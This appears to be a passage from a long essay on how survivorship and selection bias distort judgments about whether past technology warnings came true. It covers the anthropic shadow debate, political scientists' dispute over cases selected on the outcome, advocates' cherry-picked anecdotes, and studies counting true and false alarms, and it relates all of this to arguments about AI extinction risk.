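The essay is a useful corrective to collections such as the Pessimists Archive because it shows that some supposed false alarms were slow harms, or changes that later generations came to like. But its examples can't show how often past warnings were right, because the author picked them to make a point, just as Andreessen picked his. Most are also about jobs, habits and morals. The weavers were right about wages, but they did not expect looms to wipe out humanity, so their case is very weak evidence about whether people who fear extinction are right.

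### Survival

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past look safer than it was. The paper deals mainly with natural dangers, such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, because these leave traces that geologists can count.

In their example, a giant eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 such planets, about 500 have an eruption, and people survive on about 50 of those. With the 500 planets that have no eruption, that makes about 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving one, the share of inhabited planets with an eruption in their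 past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The historical record understates the risk more as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody ever survived one, no inhabited planet would have a record of one, however dangerous the planet was. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this calculation answers the wrong question. It assumes a known danger and works out what record survivors will probably see, whereas real people have to infer the danger from the record. Their own survival is also evidence against extreme danger, because people on very dangerous planets rarely last long.

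The table illustrates this with two kinds of planet. On both, each eruption still has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. The people on one planet find exactly one eruption in their past 11 periods and wonder which kind they live on.

| | Quiet planets | Dangerous planets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption in each period | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
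| Still inhabited after 11 periods | About 391,000 | About 1,400 |
| Share of these with exactly one past eruption | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| Inhabited planets with exactly one past eruption | About 38,600 | About 540 |

Ćirković and colleagues were right that a calm record can come from a dangerous planet, and survivors on dangerous planets are more likely to find exactly one eruption in their past. But so few people survive on dangerous planets that someone who finds one eruption in 11 periods is about 72 times as likely to be on a quiet planet as on a dangerous one. The best estimate of the danger is therefore about 1 in 11, the same as the rate in the record. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out in general when the record is long enough.

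*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, makes the same point with a planet where a catastrophe kills nobody but may permanently turn the sky green. People who still see a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average. But the blue sky is also a sign that catastrophes are rare, so they can ignore its color and just count past catastrophes. A reader objected that the comparison is unfair because people could live to see a green sky but not their own extinction.

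Thomas answers this kind of objection by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, but has seen the same eruptions as the people on Earth and knows that they survived. Both have practically the same evidence, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only the Martian could have observed humanity's extinction.

Another example in the online essay involves two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. Someone picks a gun at random, plays Russian roulette with it and survives. A person who plans to keep the same gun for a second round has about a 50 percent chance of living through both rounds, while a person who plans to switch has about 1 chance in 1,000, because switching guarantees one shot with the more dangerous gun. Survivors therefore have a reason to prefer the same gun, which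 they would not have if they learned nothing from surviving.

Philosophers haven't entirely settled the matter. Thomas acknowledges that the full answer depends on disputed ideas about how people should reason when they don't know who or where they are. The online essay could rescue the original argument only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that people should think of themselves as a random sample of observers at the same point in their planets' histories. The essay finds no good reason to choose that group over any other.

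In the debate about AI, sceptics say that no prediction of human extinction has ever come true. Their opponents reply that nobody would be alive to cite one that had. The reply is correct, but by Thomas's reasoning humanity's survival is still evidence that the dangers it has already faced were not very deadly. It is much weaker evidence about a new kind of danger, and Thomas notes that there is little evidence for judging the risk of a catastrophe from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

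### Harms that nobody feared

A list of warnings also leaves out harms that nobody warned about. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded gasoline, also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants. Earlier refrigerants were poisonous or flammable, and CFCs were neither. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated this to chemists by inhaling some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. He was right about the dangers he was testing for, and nobody at the time had any reason to think CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

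The history of CFCs is therefore no evidence that people proceed with work they believe is dangerous, since the makers believed CFCs were safe. Until Molina and Rowland gave their warning in 1974, CFCs also couldn't be included in a count of how many warnings came true. Someone counting in 1970 would have missed one of the most serious environmental dangers of the century, even though factories had been making the gases for about forty years.

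## What can be inferred from cases chosen for their outcome

Suppose people have feared 100 technologies, of which 20 did serious harm and 80 did not. Writers on AI cite half of the harmful ones but only one in twenty of the harmless ones. Readers then see 10 harmful cases and 4 harmless ones, and may conclude that 71 percent of feared technologies do serious harm, when the true share is 20 percent. If writers instead cite half of the harmless cases and one in twenty of the harmful ones, readers see 40 harmless cases and 1 harmful one. The apparent share of harm falls to 1 in 41, or 2.4 percent, even though every case cited in both scenarios could be accurate.

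### The selection ratio

The *selection ratio* is how many times likelier writers are to cite a case that ended in harm than one that did not. It is 10 for the first group of writers and one-tenth for the second. A simple formula links it to what readers see:

odds of harm among cited cases = true odds of harm × selection ratio

The odds of harm are the number of harmful cases divided by the number of harmless ones. In the example, the true odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 10 gives 2.5, which means five harmful cases for every two harmless ones. The share of harmful cases is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 2.5/3.5, or 71 percent.

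The formula follows from counting the cited cases. If N technologies were feared, a share p of them did harm, and writers cite a fraction *a* of the harmful cases and a fraction *b* of the harmless ones, then they cite N × p × a harmful cases and N × (1 − p) × b harmless ones. The ratio of harmful to harmless cases cited is therefore the true odds, p/(1 − p), times the selection ratio, a/b. N cancels out, so reading more cases chosen in the same way doesn't help. Someone who finds 28 such cases, 20 of them harmful, is as badly misled as someone who finds 14, and will probably feel more confident.

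A reader who knew the selection ratio could work backward from the list to the true rate of harm by dividing by that ratio. The table shows this calculation for a list in which 71 percent of cases ended in harm.

| Selection ratio | True share that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 83 percent |
| 1 | 71 percent |
| 2 | 56 percent |
| 5 | 33 percent |
| 10 | 20 percent |
| 50 | 5 percent |

The same list could be compiled whether most feared technologies do harm or hardly any do, so readers cannot tell from the list alone which is true.

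Several fairly small biases can produce a large selection ratio, because the ratios for successive steps multiply. Suppose that 20 percent of cases were harmful, and that people were one and a half times as likely to remember a disaster as a false alarm, about the advantage that famous names had in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. That bias alone would raise the apparent share of harmful cases to only 27 percent. If harmful cases were also four times as likely to leave good records, and a writer who remembered both kinds were twice as likely to choose a harmful one, the combined ratio would be 12 and the apparent share would be 75 percent. Biases can also cancel out, so a writer who preferred false alarms strongly enough could end up with a representative list by accident.

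Suppose that 10 of the 80 harmless technologies turned out harmless only because people averted a real danger, so that the danger was real in 30 of the 100 cases. Writers who cite half of the harmless cases will then include about 5 averted dangers among their 40 supposed false alarms. A careful reader would find that the danger was real in 6 of the 41 cases listed, or about 15 percent. That is much more accurate than 2.4 percent, but still only half the true share.

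### The makers who stopped

A list of disasters also misrepresents how people behave. Suppose 100 makers believe their work is dangerous. Sixty proceed and 40 stop, and 12 of the 60 cause harm. Someone who studies the 12 disasters will find that the maker proceeded every time, and may conclude that people who fear their own work always continue, when only 60 percent did. If only 10 of the 100 had proceeded and 2 of them had caused harm, every maker on the list would still be one who proceeded.

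No selection ratio can correct the estimate in this case, because makers who stop cannot appear on a list of disasters their products caused. The list is therefore compatible with any number of makers having stopped. Adding the 48 makers who proceeded without causing harm would show that only 20 percent of those who proceeded did harm, but the apparent rate of proceeding would still be 100 percent.

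Lists of failures can even lead people to blame something that helps. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler (2021), in *Thinking Clearly with Data*, imagine a band director who looks back at 88 competitions in which the band played badly. Extra rehearsals came before 80 of them, which makes rehearsing look like a mistake. But extra rehearsals also came before 300 of the band's 312 good performances, so they preceded most of the failures only because they preceded nearly every competition. The band played well 79 percent of the time after extra rehearsals and 60 percent after an easy week.

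Someone who reads about harmful companies could mistake common traits of founders for warning signs. Most of the founders of these companies may have been ambitious and impatient with critics, but those traits may be just as common among the founders of companies that sold harmless products, whom nobody has investigated.

Inquiries into accidents run this risk too. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven people died. But Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler point out that anyone judging the managers' decision should also ask how often engineers had raised sound objections before launches that went well. If they did so before almost every launch, their objection to this one was weak evidence that it would end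 in disaster.

The same question applies to memos in which employees of AI companies worry about a system. To judge how alarming such a memo is, a reader would need to know how many similar memos employees had written about systems that caused no trouble.

Waldner and Smith's *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* shows that research covering every existing country can still be biased if countries survive at different rates, partly because of the factor being studied. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly noted that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. A study of the countries that remain therefore leaves out nearly all their competitors. Similarly, a survey of every AI company would miss anyone who left the industry, or never joined it, because they feared the technology.

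### What one case can prove

One well-documented case of someone knowingly building something dangerous refutes the claim that nobody would, however the writer found it. But the case has to match the claim. A company that accepted a danger to its customers shows that people will risk other people's lives for money, but not that they will risk their own lives and everybody else's, which is what critics say AI developers are doing.

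One case can also show how something happens. The tobacco companies' files let historians follow a warning from a company chemist to the executives, and see the executives decide to call for more research. If an AI company began to answer every safety concern by funding studies that never reached a conclusion, a reader of tobacco history would recognize the pattern sooner than most people. But the reader would still need evidence from the AI company itself to show that it was using the same tactic.

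Investigators can sometimes learn about causes from bad outcomes alone, if they already know what is normal. When the United States Centers for Disease Control investigates a cancer cluster in a town, it starts with people who are ill, but it can compare the chemical levels around them with those in ordinary towns. Even with this advantage, such investigations rarely identify a cause. When one finds a suspicious chemical, the usual next step is a study that chooses people by their exposure to it, whether or not they are ill. Nobody has a similar baseline for the number of memos expressing fear in an ordinary company's files.

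### The dispute among political scientists

Political scientists have argued for decades about cases chosen for their outcome, because they often study rare and dramatic events such as wars and revolutions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes (1990) tested some well-known conclusions by adding cases that earlier scholars had left out.

Scholars had concluded that poor countries grow faster if their governments suppress trade unions. They based this on a few successful countries, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose governments all tightly controlled workers. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for severe repression, and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, more repression went with faster growth. In a much larger group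 of developing countries, the relationship disappeared because the governments of slow-growing countries repressed workers just as often.

Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help set off revolutions. Skocpol had concentrated on France, Russia and China, with a few contrasting countries. Geddes turned to Latin American countries that she judged to have the kind of society where, under the theory, a threat should lead to revolution. She looked for wars in which the loser was invaded or gave up territory. Seven such defeats were not followed by revolution within 20 years, and two revolutions occurred without a recent defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fit the theory.

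The same test would work on claims about technology. Someone who cites the tobacco companies as evidence that secrecy leads to disaster could look for secretive companies whose products turned out to be harmless. If there were many, secrecy would be a poor warning sign.

Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba wrote in a 1994 textbook that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it, unless the researcher also considers cases that turned out differently. Their advice about such studies was "avoid them!" In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), Collier and Mahoney thought this went too far and defended several uses of these studies.

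Cases chosen for their outcome can show that a supposed cause of disaster isn't necessary, since a single disaster without it is enough. The makers of CFCs knew of no danger to the ozone layer, so they had none to hide, which shows that a technology can do enormous harm without a cover-up. Researchers can also use these cases to find causes that nobody had thought of, then test them on other cases. Historians can ask what would have happened if one thing had been different, for example if the tobacco companies had published their chemists' findings in 1953. Their answers depend on judgment, but good evidence about the people involved can make some answers much more plausible than others.

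Collier and Mahoney also criticized Geddes for testing Skocpol's theory against Latin American cases. Skocpol had limited the theory to wealthy, ambitious agricultural states that had never been colonies, and she had explicitly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. Evidence from Latin America therefore couldn't refute it unless Geddes first showed that this limit was unreasonable, which she did not try to do.

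People who argue about AI draw similar limits when they say that coffee is nothing like an intelligent machine. This is a fair objection, but it also weakens comparisons with cigarettes for the same reason. A limit is more convincing if the writer states it before looking at how the cases ended and applies it to all examples, whether or not they support the argument.

Collier and Mahoney had a different objection to the result about trade unions. Choosing only cases with a high outcome usually makes a real relationship look weaker, but Geddes had found a stronger relationship among the fast-growing countries. They suspected that this contrast was partly due to which countries she had included and how she had classified them. They thought a few changes, such as adding Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines to one comparison and reclassifying Chile, Argentina and Uruguay, might remove much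 of the contrast.

An example with imaginary data on regional governments' performance and citizens' involvement in public life shows why a relationship usually looks weaker when cases are chosen for their outcome. Across all the governments, each extra point of involvement went with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among governments that scored at least 120 out of 200 for performance, the figure was only 0.18. A region with uninvolved citizens could get into this top group only if something else, such as wealth, had raised its score. These regions made involvement seem less important than it was.

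Someone who studied only disasters could underestimate the value of early evidence in the same way. Suppose that dangers with strong early evidence usually turn out to be more harmful than dangers with weak evidence. Some technologies with weak early evidence will still become disasters, for reasons nobody foresaw. A collection of disasters will include those but leave out the many weakly supported fears that came to nothing, so the reader may decide that early evidence hardly matters and give well-supported and wild warnings equal weight.

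Collier and Mahoney criticized Geddes and the textbook, but they did not think that studying a case in more depth could cure selection bias. A historian could read all 14 million documents in the tobacco archive and still not know whether other companies behave like tobacco companies. Collier and Mahoney also warned that scholars who study extreme cases closely tend to find unusual combinations of causes, and may then exaggerate how much those causes matter elsewhere.

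The two sides disagreed less than some of their language suggests. Geddes called studies of cases chosen for their outcome "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about", and objected only to using them to test a theory. King, Keohane and Verba conceded later in their textbook that such a study might be a useful first step. The dispute was about whether these cases can reveal causes. Nobody in it defended using a collection of wars to estimate how often countries go to war. People make a similar estimate when they use a collection of disasters to judge how often a feared technology does harm.

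### Cases chosen by an advocate

Scholars who choose their cases badly are usually trying to find something out, whereas an advocate starts with a conclusion and looks for a case that supports it.

In 2024 a blogger who takes the danger of AI seriously tried to work out why comparing AI to coffee persuades intelligent people. Taken literally, the argument is that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. The blogger said this was like arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

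The blogger looked for a better version of the argument. The coffee story could serve to remind readers of other panics they already know about, which would be reasonable if panics over nothing were more common than failures to worry enough, but people who mention coffee rarely try to show this. They probably don't mean that most technologies turn out well, because they also cite fears of overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They probably don't mean that predictions of the end of the world always fail either, because few people thought that overpopulation would kill everyone. If they mean lesser disasters too, some that killed millions have happened, such as the Second World War and AIDS.

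The blogger then noticed an argument of the same form on the other side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The blogger had always enjoyed this story as a warning against certainty that superintelligent machines are impossible. But one expert's mistake about atoms is no more evidence about AI than one mistaken fear of coffee. At most, each story refutes the few people who are completely certain.

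The blogger used the war in Ukraine to explain the difference between good and bad examples. Suppose a hundred things matter about as much as the quality of a country's tanks, and someone says that Russia will win because it has good tanks. If that person went looking for points in Russia's favor, the tanks are almost no evidence, because Russia was bound to be better at something. If the person picked one of the hundred things at random and it happened to favor Russia, that is weak evidence.

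A true warning found by searching for one can be very weak evidence of how often warnings are true. Suppose there have been 50 past warnings, and a reader thinks it equally likely that 10 percent or 50 percent of warnings are true. An advocate searches all 50 and presents one that was true. The advocate was practically certain to find one if the rate is 50 percent, and had a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) if it is 10 percent. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one theory than under the other, is therefore about 1.005. The reader should now give the higher rate a 50.1 percent chance.

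Drawing one warning at random and finding that it was true is much better evidence. The chance of this is 50 percent under one theory and 10 percent under the other, a ratio of 5, so the same reader should now give the higher rate an 83 percent chance. The evidence is stronger because of how the warning was found, even if it is the same warning in both situations.

A false alarm drawn at random would be weaker evidence. The chance of drawing one is 90 percent if few warnings are true and 50 percent if half are, so it favors the lower rate by a ratio of 1.8. Someone who started at even odds and picked the coffee scare at random should now put the chance that few warnings are true at 64 percent, while someone who heard about it from an advocate should hardly change their estimate.

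An advocate can provide real evidence by producing many cases, but only if the supply of such cases is limited. The table compares the random draw with searches of the same 50 warnings.

| Evidence | Chance if 10 percent are true | Chance if 50 percent are true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate finds at least 1 true warning | 99.5 percent | Almost 100 percent | 1.005 |
| Advocate finds at least 5 | 57 percent | Almost 100 percent | 1.8 |
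| Advocate finds at least 10 | 2.5 percent | Almost 100 percent | 41 |
| One warning drawn at random is true | 10 percent | 50 percent | 5 |

Ten true warnings out of 50 would be strong evidence against the lower rate. But if there have been 500 warnings, about 50 would be true even at a rate of 10 percent. An advocate could then easily find ten, so the ratio would fall back to almost exactly 1. People have worried about far more than 50 things, so a list of a dozen disasters, or a dozen false alarms, is much weaker evidence than it looks.

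### What an audience can correct for

The economics paper *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a speaker who knows several true anecdotes and can pass on only one. A perfectly rational listener expects a biased choice and allows for it, so the speaker can't mislead the listener on average. But the listener still learns less than from a typical anecdote, because unusual ones are an imprecise guide to the truth. Even a small difference between the speaker's and listener's aims can lead to very unrepresentative anecdotes. A listener may therefore be better off hearing from someone with the same aims who knows only a few anecdotes than from someone with different aims who knows hundreds.

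*Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models how people share evidence that they can hide but can't fake. As communication becomes more reliable, people in the model disclose less, until they reveal only the most favorable evidence. A listener who receives a very favorable item may infer that the speaker is hiding many unfavorable ones. Similarly, a suspicious reader could take an unusually apt historical comparison as a sign that the writer rejected many others.

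Results selected for being the best can still be informative. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the best results from a large sample with the same number of random results. They found that which set is more informative depends on how the data vary. The best results are more informative if the data follow a bell curve and the audience knows about the selection. Suppose a school shows visitors only the highest mark in a class of thirty. Visitors who know this can allow for it, and the highest of thirty marks varies less by luck than the mark of one random pupil.

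This advantage disappears when a case can only be true or false. An advocate choosing the best of 50 warnings will choose a true one, and nearly any group of 50 contains one. An advocate's worst disaster could still help readers judge how bad things can get, as long as they know that it is the worst and roughly how many technologies it was chosen from.

Real audiences don't correct for selection as well as the ideal audiences in these models. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which some participants played researchers who could choose a sample to win approval, and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve. The researchers chose their samples much as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from the best response. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. Evaluators in this experiment were playing a game about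 selection, whereas someone who reads about leaded gasoline in a newspaper may not think about selection at all.

### Counterexamples and silence

When one person mentions coffee and another replies with tobacco, neither example shows how often new products cause harm, because both people could have found their examples whatever the true rate. Together the two cases establish only that some fears are groundless and others are not. Tobacco is still a worthwhile reply to someone who believes that fears about new products are always foolish. It can also start a more useful discussion of what people could have known at the time that distinguished cigarettes from coffee.

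Sometimes an advocate cites a case as a challenge, on the understanding that an opponent who can't match it has lost. If the opponent searched 50 past warnings for a true one and found none, their silence would be strong evidence that true warnings are rare. But people also fail to reply because they are busy or have never studied the history. Suppose that happens 30 percent of the time, however many warnings were true. Then the chance of silence is 30.4 percent if a tenth of warnings are true and 30 percent if half are. The ratio of these chances is only 1.01, so silence is very weak evidence that true warnings are rare.

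An opponent's silence is stronger evidence when there are few cases to search. If there have been only five relevant warnings, the chance that none was true is 59 percent at the lower rate and 3 percent at the higher one. If, as before, 30 percent of opponents would say nothing anyway, the chance of silence is 71 percent at the lower rate and 32 percent at the higher one, a ratio of 2.2 in favor of the lower rate.

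The best-known sceptics' silence about cases that would help their argument is poor evidence that no such cases exist, even though there may be few developers who feared their own technology. These sceptics hardly mention recombinant DNA, which would help them.

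## Attempts to count true and false alarms

Several researchers have checked how many of dozens of past warnings were right. One judged that more than half were true, and another that hardly any of the dangers were as serious as people had claimed. They disagreed about some of the facts, but they also collected different kinds of cases and defined a false warning differently.

The table compares four of these attempts: a 2004 book by the sociologist Allan Mazur; the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *But is it true?* (1995); the European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies (2001); and *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007).

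| Who | Cases | Question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | 31 alarms in the American news, 1948–1971 | Did scientists later agree that the danger was real? | 18 true, 13 false |
| Wildavsky | Dozens of environmental controversies | Was the danger as serious as campaigners said? | Not in any case |
| European Environment Agency, 2001 | 14 well-known hazards | How well did governments respond? | All 14 did harm |
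| Hansen and colleagues | 88 claims that a regulation was needless | Did regulators act against a danger that wasn't there? | Yes in 4 cases |

### Alarms that made the news

Mazur's cases came from *Technology and Social Shock*, Edward Lawless's 1977 study of public alarms. Lawless's team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried part of the public, and picked 45 to examine in detail. They wanted these to be representative but followed no strict rule in picking them. They left out transport accidents, factory fires, and workplace hazards such as mining disasters.

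Mazur took 31 of these cases, including alarms about DDT, birth control pills, nuclear weapons tests and fluoride in drinking water. He wanted old cases because opinion on many had changed since Lawless wrote. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he judged 58 percent of the warnings true.

This is probably the best of the four estimates of how often public warnings about technology prove right, because Lawless's team picked cases for the alarm they caused, not for how they ended. It is still rough, because even if the team had drawn its 31 cases at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. The sample also lacks warnings that never reached the newspapers and warnings about workplaces, where dangers such as asbestos dust were often real.

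Mazur also looked for signs people could have used at the time to judge which alarms to believe. The source mattered most. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognized institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was quiet than during a run of other health scares. The volume of coverage made no difference. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, journalist J.W. Anderson's review of the book, hyped warnings were right about as often as those that got routine treatment.

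Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* warned about DDT and other pesticides in 1962, and DDT did devastate some bird populations. Yet the book looked doubtful by both useful signs. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

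Mazur found these signs by studying the same 31 cases, so part of the pattern may be luck. The alarm over recombinant DNA came a few years later, so it offers a partial test. Highly reputable scientists raised it, and their main fear proved unfounded. But they were warning of a possible danger rather than reporting a research result, so they weren't quite the kind of source Mazur found reliable.

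The same is true of company heads who give a percentage chance of an AI catastrophe, and they speak amid constant news about other dangers from AI. Published experiments in which AI models misbehave are closer to what Mazur had in mind, though experiments on today's models are only indirect evidence about a future catastrophe.

### Two one-sided collections

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, covers hazards already known to have caused harm, whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. For example, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the sharp dust from asbestos was injuring people. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. The volume describes all 14 of its cases as false negatives,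 but says in its conclusions that some of the harm could not have been foreseen.

The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary. They were referred to *Facts Versus Fears*, a booklet on about 25 supposed health scares from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), a group that campaigns against fears it considers unfounded. The editors offered to include the half dozen strongest cases, but the people who had recommended the booklet did not accept.

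The editors took this to mean that the examples were not robust enough. That may be right, but the industry representatives might also have been reluctant to help with a book that argued for more precaution. The editors mentioned two other candidates, the year 2000 computer bug and a ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea, but gave neither a chapter.

Wildavsky wanted to find out whether people without scientific training could check environmental claims for themselves, so he recruited students who weren't scientists and read the research behind each controversy with them. They concluded that the ban on DDT had done more harm than good, that asbestos in schools posed no detectable danger to children, and that there was no credible evidence for fears of global warming. Wildavsky made a partial exception for CFCs. He thought unlimited growth in emissions was unwise but saw no clear evidence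 that the ozone layer was thinning worldwide.

Wildavsky was wrong about global warming and ozone, which shows why Mazur preferred to wait a few decades before judging. His sample was also skewed. In The New Republic's *Balance in the Earth*, the historian Alan Brinkley called the examples selective and noted that Wildavsky was silent on air and water pollution, whose dangers nobody could deny. Leaving out the least disputed dangers makes warnings look less reliable than they are. Neither Wildavsky's collection nor the European one can supply a base rate. He titled his conclusion "Rejecting the Precautionary Principle", while the European editors wanted governments to use that principle more.

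### Eighty-eight accusations

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious danger before anyone has firmly proved it. Critics say this leads to many needless rules, and Hansen and colleagues set out to test that complaint. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner updated the work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's second volume partly to fill the gap left by the first. They attribute 28 of the 88 accusations in their full list at least partly to the ACSH booklet.

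A case counted as a *regulatory false positive* only if regulators had suspected a danger and acted to reduce it, such as with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that danger.

To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then by national agencies. If they found neither, they turned to individual studies. When experts disagreed, they usually rejected the case.

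| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 | Acid rain, which had damaged some mountain forests |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
| Danger defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where critics of restrictions had ignored radioactive waste |
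| One danger traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Some of these verdicts are more convincing than others. American regulators never banned nitrites. In 1978 they lowered the permitted amount and made bacon producers add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the carcinogens from forming. These rules kept the protection against botulism, so it is hard to call them needless.

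The case of nuclear power is weaker. Hansen and Tickner argued that its critics had to consider the high cost of nuclear electricity as well as accidents and waste. Cost may well explain why American companies stopped ordering reactors, but it isn't a danger that a safety rule could prevent.

Saccharin is the clearest of the four accepted cases. The United States required a warning label in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it doesn't do so in people. American regulators held back new approvals of food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, from the late 1960s until the 1980s, although the World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food treated with the usual doses was safe to eat. Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, destroyed much of the American corn harvest in 1970. The government had farmers plant extra corn the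 next year, but the blight did much less damage when it returned.

### The swine flu program of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists had several reasons to expect it to return. New strains tended to cause a few cases late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. Some thought major epidemics occurred roughly every eleven years, and the last three had been in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another theory was that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years.

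One member of the government's advisory committee on vaccines suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others dismissed this during a break, because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people started falling ill. In March President Gerald Ford consulted leading experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead, though many of them felt he had already decided. Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate all 200 million Americans.

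British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The program went on anyway, until doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease had affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 people who had the vaccine, compared with fewer than one in a million of those who had not. The government suspended the program after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the program and paid another $83 million to people who sued.

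Hansen and Tickner counted this as a false positive but doubted that Ford had overreacted, given what scientists knew at the time. The British experiment supports the verdict better than the healthy winter does, because it suggests that the virus was never very dangerous, whereas a real danger can pass by luck. The corn blight verdict is harder to defend, since the disease did return and probably did less damage only because the weather had changed.

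### Cox's criticism

The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the count an excellent idea but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had decided which dangers were real. They had sometimes counted a danger as real because a company had contaminated its own product, or because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure. They had also treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true, and disputed statistical links between a substance and a disease as proof of causation. Cox argued that even a danger that doesn't exist can count as real by these standards, which might be why they found so few false positives.

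The contaminated product Cox had in mind was probably Perrier mineral water, since benzene in Perrier is one of the 28 "real risks". Benzene causes leukemia, but the bottles Perrier sold in 1990 contained only traces of it, so the danger to drinkers was probably negligible.

Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In a 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that sorting the cases was partly subjective and that other researchers might get a somewhat different number. They said they had tried to make their method transparent enough for others to repeat, and they remained confident that genuine false positives were few. This is only a partial answer, because Cox had challenged particular reasons for calling a danger real, and the chapter does not defend those reasons.

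The objection could change the result considerably. If half of the 28 dangers counted as real were negligible, and regulators had acted against all 14, there would be 18 false positives instead of 4.

### Why 4 in 88 is not the rate of false alarms

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", but they did not count false negatives. Their 88 cases were accusations that a regulation was needless, not a sample of warnings. Four of the 88 accusations, or about 5 percent, passed a strict test, but that is not the rate of false alarms among warnings.

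Such a list would leave out warnings that everyone accepts, like the one about thalidomide, and false alarms that everyone has forgotten. The first omission makes false alarms look more common and the second makes them look rarer, so it is hard to say which way the list is skewed overall.

The requirement that regulators acted excludes every false alarm they rightly ignored. For example, no court or government stopped the Large Hadron Collider, so the fear that it would destroy the Earth could not count as a false alarm. The better regulators are at recognizing false alarms, the fewer this method will find. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the precautionary principle, complained about this requirement in an article for Cambridge Network, and also objected that Hansen and Tickner had treated the dangers of genetically modified crops as unsettled.

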